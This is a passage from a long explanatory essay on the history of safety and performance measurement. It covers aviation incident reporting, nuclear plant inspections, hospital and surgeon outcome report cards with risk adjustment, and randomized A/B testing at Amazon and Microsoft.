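| Earlier violations | No limit | None on record since 1975 (later, in the past five years) |
| What the FAA can do | Nothing | Record a violation, but not fine the pilot or suspend his license |

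The new waiver covers only inadvertent violations, and neither version covers crimes or accidents. Under the old rules the FAA could also punish recklessness, such as deliberately buzzing people on the ground, if it had evidence from another source. The confidentiality of reports became a formal regulation.

Reynard thought the FAA would eventually have abolished the broad waiver, and the reporting system with it. He judged that a reporting system could perhaps start without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity.

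The growth in reports suggests that the narrower waiver was enough. NASA received more than 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s, though the system's designers had expected 2,000. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) put the number at about 32,000 a year. Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* gave about 38,000 for the early 2000s, and ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) reported an average of 11,000 a month. Some pilots file mainly to protect their licenses rather than out of public spirit, but they still have to describe what went wrong.

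### Why the reports cannot give rates

A reporting system collects only the events that people choose to report. Suppose pilots make 1,000 altitude mistakes a year near one airport and 500 near another. If they report 10% of the mistakes near the first and 40% near the second, NASA receives 100 reports and 200 reports, and the safer airport looks twice as dangerous as the other. Nobody can correct the figures without knowing how many mistakes went unreported.

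Pilots also file far more often than others. Of the 8,846 reports in February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 and mechanics only 260. NASA does not verify reports, and fewer than a fifth enter its searchable database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. These limits matter less for finding hazards, because one report of a misleading chart is enough to get someone to check it.

The FAA learned from its separate tally of near collisions how misleading such counts can be. After the government fired most air traffic controllers for striking in 1981, the agency cited a fall in reported near collisions as a sign that flying was at least as safe as before. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, describes how a consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the nine regions and found that many had never reached the national database. The FAA then raised its figures from 286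 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. Near collisions had been rising since the strike. The undercount may not have been deliberate, since some field offices had not investigated or forwarded their reports, but it supported the agency's claim about safety.

The higher numbers did not prove flying had become more dangerous either. A pilot could report a near collision at any distance, and heavier traffic produced more reports. In 1985 there were 24 midair collisions, the second-lowest total in twenty years, and none involved an airliner.

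To estimate incident rates, researchers have to choose whom to ask, so in the early 2000s NASA surveyed thousands of pilots by telephone (Connors, Mauro and Statler 2012). NASA had carefully protected individual pilots, but it found the industry-wide results harder to publish. When a news agency requested them, NASA refused, partly because publishing them might damage public confidence in the airlines. After an outcry in Congress, it released an edited version at the end of 2007.

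### Flight recorders

Flight recorders can also supply rates. An airliner's recorder logs speed, altitude, engine power and other values throughout the flight. Investigators once read these data only after a crash. In flight data monitoring, which Americans call flight operational quality assurance, the airline copies the data from ordinary flights, and software flags any flight that exceeded a set limit, such as the maximum descent rate just before landing.

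Suppose an airline makes 2,000 landings a year at one airport and the software flags 6 percent of them, compared with 1 percent elsewhere. The airline knows the gap is real because the recorder captured every landing, but it has to ask the crews for the reason, which might be a late clearance from controllers or a badly designed approach. Recorder data and voluntary reports therefore work best together.

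Pilots had more to fear from the recorder than from NASA's form, since they could not choose what the recorder captured. Their unions worried that airlines would use the data to discipline pilots and that the FAA would use it to suspend licenses. The airlines feared that newspapers might obtain data they had given to the government and that lawyers might demand it after a crash. British Airways had analyzed recorder data for decades, but American airlines had mostly held back.

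In 1995 the FAA began funding trials. RAA, which represents regional airlines, reports that four American operators took part in the 1990s and that the number with approved programs later reached 46. Agreements between airlines and unions made the trials possible. Typically only a "gatekeeper", often a pilot the union had chosen, could connect a flight to its crew. The gatekeeper could telephone the crew to ask what had happened, and the airline deleted the information linking them to the flight soon afterwards.

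Legal protection came more slowly. The FAA first promised by letter not to punish pilots on the basis of the data. In 1996 Congress allowed the agency to withhold safety information that companies had volunteered, and in 2001 a rule barred the agency from using the data for enforcement except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. The unions had accepted the trials before that rule existed, which suggests that their agreements with employers mattered at least as much as legal protection.

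Airlines meanwhile set up their own reporting programs, in which pilots report to the company and receive limited immunity from the FAA. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Safety Plan Aims to Identify Problems Before Crashes Occur* reported that 18 airlines and cargo carriers had submitted proposals by January 2000. United's warning about Dulles had also come from an internal program, but the new programs had the FAA's consent.

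### The same valve in Ohio

The nuclear power industry had a warning similar to the one at Dulles. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the fault in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, urged the company to send customers clearer instructions. The company had not sent them by March 28, 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted.

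A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny reported this history in October 1979 and recommended that the industry set and police its own standards. The utilities were already planning to do so. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the world's first nuclear submarine, and many of its staff came from the navy.

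INPO collects reports of events at all plants, picks out the important ones and tells the other plants what to change. Its inspectors later check whether each plant has made the changes. NASA's system does not follow up its alerts, because Connell and her colleagues think that taking sides would discourage people from reporting.

INPO also inspects the plants. A team that includes staff from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant watching operators and mechanics at work. The team discusses its findings with the managers and sends a confidential report to the company's chief executive, who has to answer with a plan. From the mid-1980s, INPO also graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5.

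*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO used these grades. At an annual meeting in Atlanta, INPO showed the utilities' chief executives a slide that listed each company by name with its latest grades. An executive who had never read an inspection report now had to explain a poor grade to the people whose opinion he valued most. The industry's mutual insurance company also used the grades in setting premiums.

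### Hostages of each other

Rees's title, *Hostages of Each Other*, reflects an idea common in the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, that a serious accident at any plant could ruin every company. Suppose a utility saves $5 million a year by neglecting training, which adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost it $2 billion. The added risk has an expected cost of only $2 million a year, so the utility saves money overall. But if the accident also turned the public and the government against nuclear power and cost fifty other utilities $1 billion each, their combined expected loss would be $50 million a year, which would give them a strong reason to pay for inspections of the careless company.

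This gave nuclear companies a reason, which most industries lack, to accept measurement. A manufacturer of air conditioners usually gains when a competitor's product breaks down. Electric utilities in those years also mostly served separate territories, so one company lost little by showing another how it ran a plant.

Even so, shared interest was not always enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could fine a utility or close its plant, and Rees called it the "gorilla in the closet". For years INPO privately warned Philadelphia Electric about its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988 INPO sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and its two most senior executives soon left.

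INPO's defenders say that secrecy makes the inspections candid, because employees would tell inspectors less if their answers might appear in a newspaper. Critics reply that people who live near a plant have the strongest claim to know its grade, and that outsiders cannot judge whether an organization funded by the utilities is strict enough. A group linked to the consumer organization Public Citizen sued for INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep them secret, ruling that the government may withhold information that a company volunteers and does not normally publish. In 1993 Public Citizen used leaked inspection reports to argue that INPO had recorded problems missing from the NRC's public assessments. If so, the inspections were as candid as their defenders claimed, but the public had been getting a more favorable account of the plants.

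Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one a year by the mid-1990s. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and each shutdown cost a utility a great deal of money, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Utilities could also have gamed the figure by making the automatic system less sensitive, though other measures improved too.

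### Hospitals copy the form

Hospitals had used incident reports for decades, often to warn their lawyers and insurers of a possible claim. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, estimated in *To Err Is Human* that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year, and discussed NASA's aviation system as a model. In May 2000 NASA agreed to build a version for Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Connell, a nurse who directed the aviation system, said the new system soon received useful reports. A federal law gave the department an advantage over most hospitals by keeping such records out of lawsuits.

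Audits of ordinary hospitals found that incident reports missed most harm to patients. In 1995 David Cullen and colleagues searched for patients harmed by drugs in a Boston hospital and found 54 cases, only three of which had an incident report. In 2011 David Classen and colleagues published a larger audit of three American hospitals that had worked to improve safety. Reviewers checked 795 patients' records for warning signs, such as the use of an antidote or an unplanned return to surgery, and found 354 cases of harm. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four.

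The inspector general of the US health department reached a similar conclusion in 2012 about patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. Hospital staff had reported about 14 percent of the cases of harm, although every hospital in the study had a reporting system. For most of the unreported cases, staff had not thought the event was the kind they should report. A nurse may regard an infection after surgery as an ordinary complication, whereas a pilot who levels off at the wrong altitude knows he has made a mistake.

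Pilots also had stronger incentives to report than hospital staff did. A pilot's report could save his license, and it went to an agency that did not employ him. A nurse's report usually went to her own hospital and did not protect her from a patient's lawyer or an angry surgeon. Doctors reported much less often than nurses. They also had reason to worry about other records, since by the 1990s some states were publishing comparisons of surgeons' death rates.

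Nobody has checked the aviation system against a full record of flights, so these audits do not show that it captures a larger share of mistakes than hospital reporting does. NASA never presented its reports as a count of mistakes, and later proposals for AI incident reporting that borrow its design have the same limit. A hospital could still gain a great deal from its few reports by reading them closely and fixing the problems they reveal. The inspector general found that hospitals investigated most of the harm that staff reported but seldom changed their policies or practices as a result.

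## Comparing the results of surgeons and hospitals, 1910 to the 2000s

An incident report depends on a nurse or doctor deciding that something went wrong, but deaths and recoveries can be counted without anyone admitting a mistake. Surgeons have the most to lose from such counts, and they faced several attempts to introduce them over the twentieth century.

### Codman's cards

Ernest Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, thought that a hospital should follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked and, "if not, why not?" *The End Results of Health Care* (Donabedian, 1989) describes his "end result" system, in which each patient had a card listing the symptoms, the diagnosis on which the surgeon acted, the treatment, any complications, the final diagnosis, and the result each year afterward. A committee of trustees, administrators and doctors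 would review the cases that had gone badly and try to correct the causes.

Codman's codes for causes covered errors of skill, judgment, diagnosis, and care or equipment, as well as incurable disease, a patient's refusal of treatment, and accidents that nobody knew how to prevent. The first patient in the report on his own hospital, *A Study in Hospital Efficiency* (Codman, 1918), was a 35-year-old man with painful indigestion. Codman expected an ulcer but found none when he opened the man's abdomen. He recorded an error of diagnosis, although the man was well three years later. He thought a chief surgeon could review the cards for a 60-bed service in an hour a week.

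Codman also wanted hospitals to promote surgeons for their results, but Massachusetts General promoted them by seniority. In 1914, after 15 years there, he resigned. The day he heard that the hospital had accepted his resignation, he applied to be its surgeon-in-chief, arguing that his patients had done better than those of other surgeons. In 1915 he chaired a medical society meeting and unveiled a cartoon that showed Boston's rich as an ostrich with its head in the sand, kicking golden eggs toward Harvard's doctors. He lost his teaching post at Harvard, the chairmanship of the society and part of his income.

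By then he had his own small hospital, which he had opened in 1911. He published the results of all 337 patients from its first five years, including 123 that Russell (2025) classes as adverse. Other doctors sent him few patients, and on average the hospital was no more than half full. He closed it during the First World War and came home in 1919 in debt.

Codman's manner made him enemies, but his own report gives better reasons for his failure. Few surgeons had results so much better than their colleagues' that they would want a comparison. The reviews would create tedious committee work that nobody would pay for, and a superintendent who insisted on good results would lose his job. Patients might have demanded the figures, but they assumed somebody was already checking. Codman relied on demonstration to spread his system, so he had to persuade the surgeons it threatened. Nobody outside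 checked his figures either, and he admitted that readers had to take his word for them. He complained that trustees had a hospital's money audited but not its results.

Codman had some success. Massachusetts General was keeping end result cards by the time of the war, and he believed his plans would have succeeded if the war had not interrupted them.

### Eighty-nine of 692

The American College of Surgeons, founded in 1913, put Codman in charge of its committee on hospital standards. The College needed good records to judge applicants. It asked them for details of 50 major operations, and in its first three years it rejected 60 percent of applicants because their records were too poor to show whether they were competent.

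In 1918 the American College of Surgeons began inspecting hospitals with at least 100 beds. Only 89 of 692 met its basic standard, and some of the most prestigious hospitals in the country failed. The director announced the total in New York on October 24, 1919. The College says that the list of hospitals was burned at midnight in the furnace of the Waldorf Astoria Hotel to keep it from reporters.

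The College's governing board adopted the one-page standard that December, according to the American College of Surgeons' *The "Minimum Standard" Document*. In *75 Years of Accreditation Reflect a Surgical Legacy*, Jacobs (2026) summarizes its requirements as an organized medical staff, accurate records, safe facilities, and suitable services for diagnosis and treatment. Doctors also had to meet regularly to review their cases, which preserved part of Codman's idea. But the standard set no limit on deaths or complications, so a hospital with twice the usual death rate could still pass.

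| Date | Hospitals counted | Number that met the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 692 with at least 100 beds | 89 (13%) |
| About 1928 | 2,761 inspected | 1,919 (70%) |
| About 1931 | The large hospitals in the original survey | 93% |
| 1950 | All American hospitals | 3,290 (about half) |

The 1928 count comes from Time, and the 93 percent from a speech by the president of the American College of Surgeons, which the College printed. He had an interest in reporting success, and the two figures cover different groups of hospitals, but the growth is too large to doubt. A hospital could pass by buying an X-ray machine and keeping better records, without exposing any surgeon. The College published the names of the hospitals it approved, so trustees had something to gain from passing. It also spent over $75,000 a year on inspections and advice.

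In 1951 the College and other medical and hospital associations founded what is now the Joint Commission to take over the inspections. Accreditation was voluntary until 1965, when Congress let accredited hospitals qualify automatically for payment by the new Medicare program. After that, few hospitals could afford to do without it. The Joint Commission had more trouble adding results. It announced in 1986 that it would collect uniform data on hospitals' performance, but hospitals resisted, and more than ten years later it still did not have such data from all of them.

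### Expected deaths

Codman judged each case separately, so he did not need to adjust his figures for how sick his patients were, but comparisons of hospital death rates do need that adjustment. When the federal government published death rates for Medicare patients in 1986, the hospital with the highest rate was a hospice, whose patients were already dying.

Risk adjustment is the usual remedy. Statisticians take the records of thousands of past patients and estimate how much age, kidney failure, a weak heart and other conditions raise the chance of death. This gives each new patient a predicted risk. The sum of these risks is the number of deaths to expect if the surgeon is average. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* gives the formula that American states use for heart surgeons:

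Risk-adjusted death rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × statewide death rate

Suppose two surgeons each operate on 200 patients in a state where 3 percent of such patients die. Low-risk patients have a 1 percent chance of dying and high-risk patients a 10 percent chance.

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 180 | 100 |
| High-risk patients | 20 | 100 |
| Expected deaths | 1.8 + 2.0 = 3.8 | 1.0 + 10.0 = 11.0 |
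| Observed deaths | 5 | 9 |
| Raw death rate | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Observed ÷ expected | 1.32 | 0.82 |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 3.9% | 2.5% |

Surgeon B loses almost twice as many patients but is the better surgeon by this measure.

The adjustment can account only for what the records show. Suppose B also accepts ten patients who count as high-risk but are so frail that three of them die. These patients add three observed deaths but only one expected death, so B now has 12 of each and looks average. B could have protected the rating by turning them away.

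Chance also affects a surgeon's results. A surgeon whose true death rate is 3 percent has about a one in five chance of losing no patients in 50 operations, and about a one in sixteen chance of losing at least four, a rate of 8 percent or more.

### New York names its surgeons

In 1989 New York's health department began to collect risk and death figures for every bypass operation, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked heart artery. Death rates for heart surgery had varied widely among the state's hospitals, and the health commissioner wanted to know whether differences in the patients or in the care explained this. According to Mount Sinai's *Cardiac Surgery Reporting in NY State*, the department identified hospitals only by number when it first released the results in 1990, but named them the next day.

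The department still would not name surgeons. The Los Angeles Times' *Are Patients Entitled to Know Doctor's Record of Competence?* described a "Dr. X" who had lost 17 of every 100 bypass patients in a year, while some colleagues lost fewer than 5. The newspaper Newsday sued for the names under the state's freedom of information law. The department resisted because it thought most surgeons did too few operations in a year to give a reliable death rate. It lost the case, and Newsday published the figures in December 1991.

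The angry reaction nearly ended the program. Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996), who had all worked on it, recall in *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics* that the state's advisory committee on heart surgery voted to recommend that hospitals hide surgeons' identities from the department. In 1992 the two sides agreed that the department would publish three years of results at a time and name only surgeons who had done at least 200 operations at one hospital. The state was still publishing surgeons' results more than twenty years later, long after the officials who began the program had left.

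The published figures improved quickly. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that the risk-adjusted death rate had fallen by 41 percent between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17 to 2.45 percent. The raw death rate fell by only 21 percent, from 3.52 to 2.78 percent. The two differed because patients were sicker according to hospital records. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found that the share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease had risen from about 7 to about 17 percent in two years. If hospitals had only started to record conditions they used to ignore, expected deaths would have risen and surgeons' results would have looked better even if no more patients survived.

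Chassin and colleagues replied that the state's audits had found no significant difference between the risks hospitals reported and those in patients' medical records. This is good evidence that hospitals did not invent illnesses, but weaker evidence that they did not begin recording real ones more thoroughly, because a condition that a doctor newly notes will appear in both the report and the record.

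Some of the fall in deaths would have happened without the reports, though they may have helped. Eric Peterson and colleagues found that deaths among New York's Medicare bypass patients fell by 33 percent between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 percent nationwide. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* compared New York with Massachusetts, which had no statewide reporting, and found that deaths had fallen by a similar proportion there.

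Patients hardly used New York's bypass surgery report cards. Hospitals with significantly high death rates treated 8.7 percent of the state's bypass patients in 1989 and 9.5 percent in 1993, according to Chassin and colleagues. Yet *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* shows that patients who picked a top-rated surgeon or hospital were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter.

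Hospitals and surgeons paid more attention. St. Peter's Hospital in Albany, which had a poor rating, studied its own deaths and found that about a quarter of its emergency patients were dying, because surgeons were operating before stabilizing them. It changed the practice, and the next year no emergency patients died. Surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after a report came out.

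### Who got the operation

The most serious charge was that surgeons improved their ratings by avoiding sick patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63 percent of heart surgeons said that because of report cards they accepted only healthier patients for bypass surgery. Most cardiologists in the survey said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

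Dranove and colleagues used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to test the charge that surgeons were turning away the sickest patients. If they were, deaths after surgery would fall even if more people died overall, so the researchers also followed everyone over 65 who entered a hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Because a heart attack is an emergency, surgeons could not influence who was in this group. The researchers compared the trend in New York and Pennsylvania, which had begun publishing bypass results in 1992, with the trend in other states. They judged how sick patients had been by their hospital bills and days in hospital in the year before they were admitted.

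Bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5 percent healthier by this measure, relative to other states, while heart attack patients did not. Bypass surgery became more common among heart attack patients, but only among the healthier ones, who gained little from it. Among patients who had already been in the hospital during the year before their heart attack, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent. Hospital spending also rose. When the researchers looked only at people who had the operation, as earlier studies had done, the report cards seemed to have lowered the death rate by about one percentage point.

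One benefit was that teaching hospitals, which are probably better at difficult cases, took on a larger share of the sickest patients. Codman had wanted this kind of sorting, and had published a list of conditions he would no longer treat because his results were poor. But he expected another surgeon to accept the patients he refused, whereas in New York and Pennsylvania many of the sicker patients seem to have had no operation.

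Defenders of the reports had several replies. Peterson and colleagues found no sign that older New Yorkers had lost access to surgery, and the share who left the state for it had fallen slightly. Heart attack patients were only about a quarter of older bypass patients, and a year's hospital bills are a crude measure of illness. The rise in deaths among sicker patients was statistically significant with only one of the two start dates that Dranove and colleagues tried for New York's program. They also warned that they had measured only the first few years and that the long-run effects might be better.

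The increase in heart failure is harder to dismiss, because it persisted when the researchers used only three neighboring states for comparison. In 2006 New York conceded part of the argument when it began excluding patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts cannot pump enough blood, from the published ratings so that surgeons could operate on them without risking a worse score.

### A law and a private report

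Surgeons at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, faced a similar demand. Members of Congress suspected that too many veterans were dying after surgery. In 1985 Congress passed a law requiring the department to compare its surgical death rates with the national average, adjusted for how sick the patients were, although nobody had a national average or a method of adjustment.

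Between 1991 and 1993, the surgeon Shukri Khuri, the physician Jennifer Daley and their colleagues collected data to compare surgical death rates at 44 Veterans Affairs hospitals. Specially trained nurses recorded patients' conditions before major operations and what happened to them in the following 30 days. The nurses were not part of the surgical team, so they had less reason than surgeons to overlook complications. After the researchers adjusted for patients' risk before surgery, about half of the hospitals moved more than five places in the ranking by death rate. A law requiring the department to publish unadjusted rates would therefore have led people to blame many of the wrong hospitals.

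In 1994 the department extended the system to all its hospitals that did major surgery, as the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program. Each year a hospital received its ratio of observed to expected deaths and complications, along with the ratios of other hospitals, identified only by code. The program rated hospitals and their surgical departments, not individual surgeons. A hospital with a poor ratio could ask for a team of outside surgeons and nurses to visit and advise it. The results were private, but the department could ask a hospital to explain a poor ratio.

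To check whether the ratios measured the quality of care, Daley and colleagues sent teams to 20 surgical services with unusually good or bad results, without telling the teams which was which. The teams usually guessed correctly which kind of service they were visiting.

The department also found it easier than New York did to keep its figures private. A reporter in Florida sued for death rates from the VA's heart surgery programs, which it monitored separately. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court protects VA cardiac surgery morbidity statistics* (1996), a federal court refused in 1996 to order the release of rates for hospitals with a single heart surgery team, because the rates would identify the team's head surgeon. This protected surgeons from publicity, but it also prevented veterans from finding out which hospitals to avoid.

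Khuri and colleagues reported in 2002 that deaths within 30 days of major surgery had fallen by 27 percent, and complications by 45 percent, since data collection began. These figures made the program famous, but they compare VA hospitals only with their own past, over a decade in which anesthesia improved and surgeons everywhere replaced many large incisions with small ones.

### Hospitals without the program

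The VA started the program to meet a legal requirement, but it spread to private hospitals because the VA's results interested them. Three university hospitals tried the system in 1999, and the American College of Surgeons then ran a larger trial with federal money. In 2004 the College opened the program to any hospital willing to pay a fee and employ a nurse to collect the data, and several hundred eventually joined.

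In 2009 Bruce Hall and colleagues reported that 66 percent of the participating hospitals they studied had reduced their risk-adjusted death rates and 82 percent had reduced their complication rates. Again, they did not compare these hospitals with hospitals outside the program.

Two studies published together in 2015 compared hospitals in the program with hospitals outside it. Nicholas Osborne and colleagues matched 263 participating hospitals with 526 others and analyzed the results of more than a million Medicare patients. Results were improving slightly in both groups, and joining the program made no significant difference over the next three years. David Etzioni and colleagues studied academic hospitals and also found that participants had not improved faster.

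Both studies used billing records, which miss many complications that a trained nurse would find. That could hide a real improvement in complications, but it probably doesn't explain why the studies found no effect on deaths, which billing records capture well. Neither study covered the VA hospitals of the 1990s, which may have had more room to improve because they were under pressure from Congress and some had serious problems. Even so, the private hospitals' experience makes it likely that much of the VA's 27 percent drop in the death rate would have happened without the program.

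Osborne and colleagues suggested that hospitals may not know how to act on a bad ratio. Heart surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont had tried to solve this problem in the early 1990s. They shared their results privately, trained in quality improvement methods, and visited one another's operating rooms to see what colleagues did differently. In 1996 Gerald O'Connor and colleagues reported that deaths after the visits were 24 percent lower than expected. *Cardiac surgery report cards* recommends this approach to improve care without encouraging surgeons to avoid high-risk patients. But the northern New England study had no control group either, and deaths in Massachusetts, where surgeons had no such program, fell by about as much.

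## Randomized online experiments, 1990s to 2026

The heart surgeons of northern New England had no control group, but a company with a website can create one in minutes. In an A/B test, software randomly assigns visitors to see either the current page or a changed one, and records what each group does.

These tests threaten the people whose job is to know what customers want, such as product managers, designers and marketing executives. In a company that does not test, the most senior person involved usually settles an argument about a web page. Promoters of testing call this person's view the HiPPO, for "highest-paid person's opinion". A company that tests can reject that opinion based on the results of a two-week test.

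### How an A/B test works

Suppose an online shop has designed a new checkout page. Its software randomly assigns each visitor to group A, the control, which sees the old page, or group B, the treatment, which sees the new one. Returning visitors stay in the same group. Because assignment is random, two large groups will be nearly identical in age, income, patience and everything else that might affect buying. This includes traits that nobody recorded, which risk adjustment cannot balance.

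Both groups must use the site during the same period. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) describes a two-week test on MSN Real Estate, the company's property site, in which a new version raised the rate of clicks by about 2 percent. If the team had shown everyone the old version in the first week and the new one in the second, it would have measured a rise of 11 percent, because visitors clicked more in the second week whichever version they saw.

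The shop should also choose one measure of success before it starts, such as the share of visitors who buy something. Otherwise its managers can search the results for a measure that improved. If they look at 20 unrelated measures, about one will seem to have changed even when the new page makes no difference.

A significance test then shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a result is significant if this would happen less than 5 percent of the time, which requires a difference between the groups of at least 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance, √(2σ²/n), where n is the number of visitors in each group and σ is the standard deviation of the measure.

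The shop also wants a good chance, usually 80 percent, of noticing a real improvement. For that, the true difference Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting Δ equal to 2.8 × √(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 16σ²/Δ²

For a yes-or-no outcome such as a purchase, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the share of visitors who buy. If 5 percent buy, σ² is 0.0475. To detect a relative increase of 5 percent, from 5 to 5.25 percent, the shop needs 16 × 0.0475/0.0025², or about 122,000 visitors in each group.

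| Improvement to detect | Share of visitors who buy | Visitors needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | From 5% to 5.5% | 30,000 |
| 5% | From 5% to 5.25% | 122,000 |
| 1% | From 5% to 5.05% | 3 million |
| 0.5% | From 5% to 5.025% | 12 million |

Large sites care about the bottom rows because a typical improvement is below 1 percent, according to Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) in *Power Analysis is Essential*. They repeated a test from a 2023 marketing article, which had reported that rounding the corners of square buttons raised clicks by 55 percent. The article relied on 919 visits, so only a difference of about 50 percent or more could have passed the significance test. The new tests, on SeaWorld's Orlando site and two Norwegian shopping sites, had roughly 2 to 3 million users each. Their estimates ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 percent, and none was significant.

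Faulty software can also ruin a test. When the foundation behind Wikipedia tried rounded corners on its donation box, donations seemed to fall by 15 percent. The staff found this implausible and asked an outside statistician, who noticed that the two groups should have been equal in size but were not. A bug had affected either how visitors were assigned to groups or how the data were recorded. Microsoft looked for such faults with A/A tests, in which both groups see the same page, so a significant difference may indicate a fault. One of these tests exposed a bug that had also been corrupting the ordinary reports for Microsoft's support site.

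### Amazon's shopping cart

Amazon built its testing system in the 1990s. In 1998 Greg Linden, one of its early engineers, wanted the site to recommend products based on what was in a customer's shopping cart, much as supermarkets put candy beside the till. He built a prototype and showed it to colleagues. In his account, which O'Reilly's *A/B Testing* quotes, a senior vice-president of marketing was "dead set against it" because it might distract people from paying, and persuaded others to oppose it. The company told Linden to stop working on the idea.

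Linden prepared a test anyway. He later wrote that the vice-president was angry, but that even top executives found it hard to block a test at Amazon because they would have had to argue that trying the idea would do serious harm. The recommendations won by a wide margin, and Amazon launched them.

The vice-president's worry was reasonable, because shoppers do abandon their carts, and a test was the cheapest way to find out whether he was right. The story comes from the engineer who won the argument, and engineers seldom write about tests that proved an executive right. But it shows that winning an argument in a meeting no longer let a senior executive at Amazon decide what customers would see. Marketing lost a larger argument when Amazon tested television advertising in two markets for 15 months, decided it was not worth the money, and stopped.

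### Seven people at Microsoft

Microsoft had grown rich by planning each release of Office for about three years and then shipping it. In October 2005 its chief technical officer, Ray Ozzie, wrote a memo about the threat from internet services. Among other things, he urged the company to measure how people responded to its websites and keep the most effective designs. A few months later Ronny Kohavi, who had recently joined from Amazon, proposed a testing system that every Microsoft site could use. His team started in March 2006 and had seven people by the end of the summer.

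Microsoft's search and MSN teams already showed different pages to different visitors, but most people did not check whether the differences in results could be due to chance. Some told Kohavi's team that they didn't need to, since election polls used only a few thousand people and Microsoft had millions of visitors. But detecting a change of 0.05 percentage points, as a website may need to, takes far more people than estimating a vote to within 3 points.

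Other objections had more to do with status. Program managers were paid to choose features and designers to produce good designs, so they found it hard to offer several versions and admit that they did not know which was best. Some said, "we know what to do. It's in our DNA". Most software teams' goals were also about shipping on time, so a manager could declare success at launch, before anyone knew whether customers liked the product. Managers had little to gain from testing, which could undo that success.

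Some companies ordered people to test. Gary Loveman, who ran the casino company Harrah's, said that starting a program without an experiment was one of three ways to get fired there, along with stealing and harassing women. Kohavi's team had to persuade people instead. It taught a monthly class on statistics, which at first could not fill its 20 or so places, but by 2009 more than 500 people had taken it and it had a waiting list. The team also published a technical paper in 2007, partly to establish its members as experts, put up posters reading "Experiment or Die!", and gave away thousands of rubber hippos as a joke about the HiPPO.

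The team also offered a polo shirt to anyone who could correctly guess the results of at least six of eight past tests, saying for each whether A, B or neither had won. More than 200 people entered and nobody won, though about four in 200 would have won by guessing at random. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, slightly fewer than random guessing would give. The team had probably picked surprising tests, so the quiz exaggerates how bad people's judgment was. Still, when MSN Real Estate tested six designs for a search box, only three of 21 people picked the winner in advance, no better than chance. Google was meanwhile trying to make use of employees' guesses through prediction markets.

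Testing could also help junior staff win arguments. A European site manager argued that Hotmail should open in a new browser tab, so that visitors would still have the MSN home page open after reading their email, but the manager's colleagues all disagreed. In a test on a million British visitors, the change increased clicks on the home page by 8.9 percent. The manager wrote afterward that "now they have all changed their minds."

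Across Microsoft's well-run tests, about a third of ideas improved the measure they targeted, a third made no significant difference and a third made it worse. Many colleagues had expected Microsoft to do better when the team quoted similar figures from other companies. The success rate across all ideas, including untested ones, may have been higher, since teams are more likely to test ideas they doubt. But Amazon tested almost every new feature and also succeeded less than half the time.

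Without tests, many of the failures would have gone unnoticed. Office Online replaced a yes-or-no rating question with a five-star scale and lost more than 80 percent of its responses. It took eight months to discover the problem and replace the scale. A 3 percent loss would probably have continued for years.

The new system ran two experiments in fiscal year 2007, eight in 2008 and 44 in 2009. Its users included Xbox, the MSN home pages and Microsoft's support site. It spread by demonstration, with help from an executive's memo. In 2009, Kohavi and colleagues doubted that they had changed many people's yearly performance goals.

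### From dozens of tests to 100,000

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, grew faster than the rest of the company because its engineers had their own testing system and used the same statistical methods as Kohavi's team. In 2012 a Bing employee suggested a different way to display ad headlines. Program managers gave the idea a low priority, and no one tested it for more than six months, until an engineer saw that it would take only a few days to build. The change raised revenue by 12 percent, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, with no sign of harm to users. Kohavi and Stefan Thomke, who described the test in Harvard Business Review in 2017, also wrote that only about 10 to 20 percent of experiments at Google and Bing had positive results. That is lower than the original rate of one third at Microsoft, probably because the engineers had already made most of the easy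 improvements.

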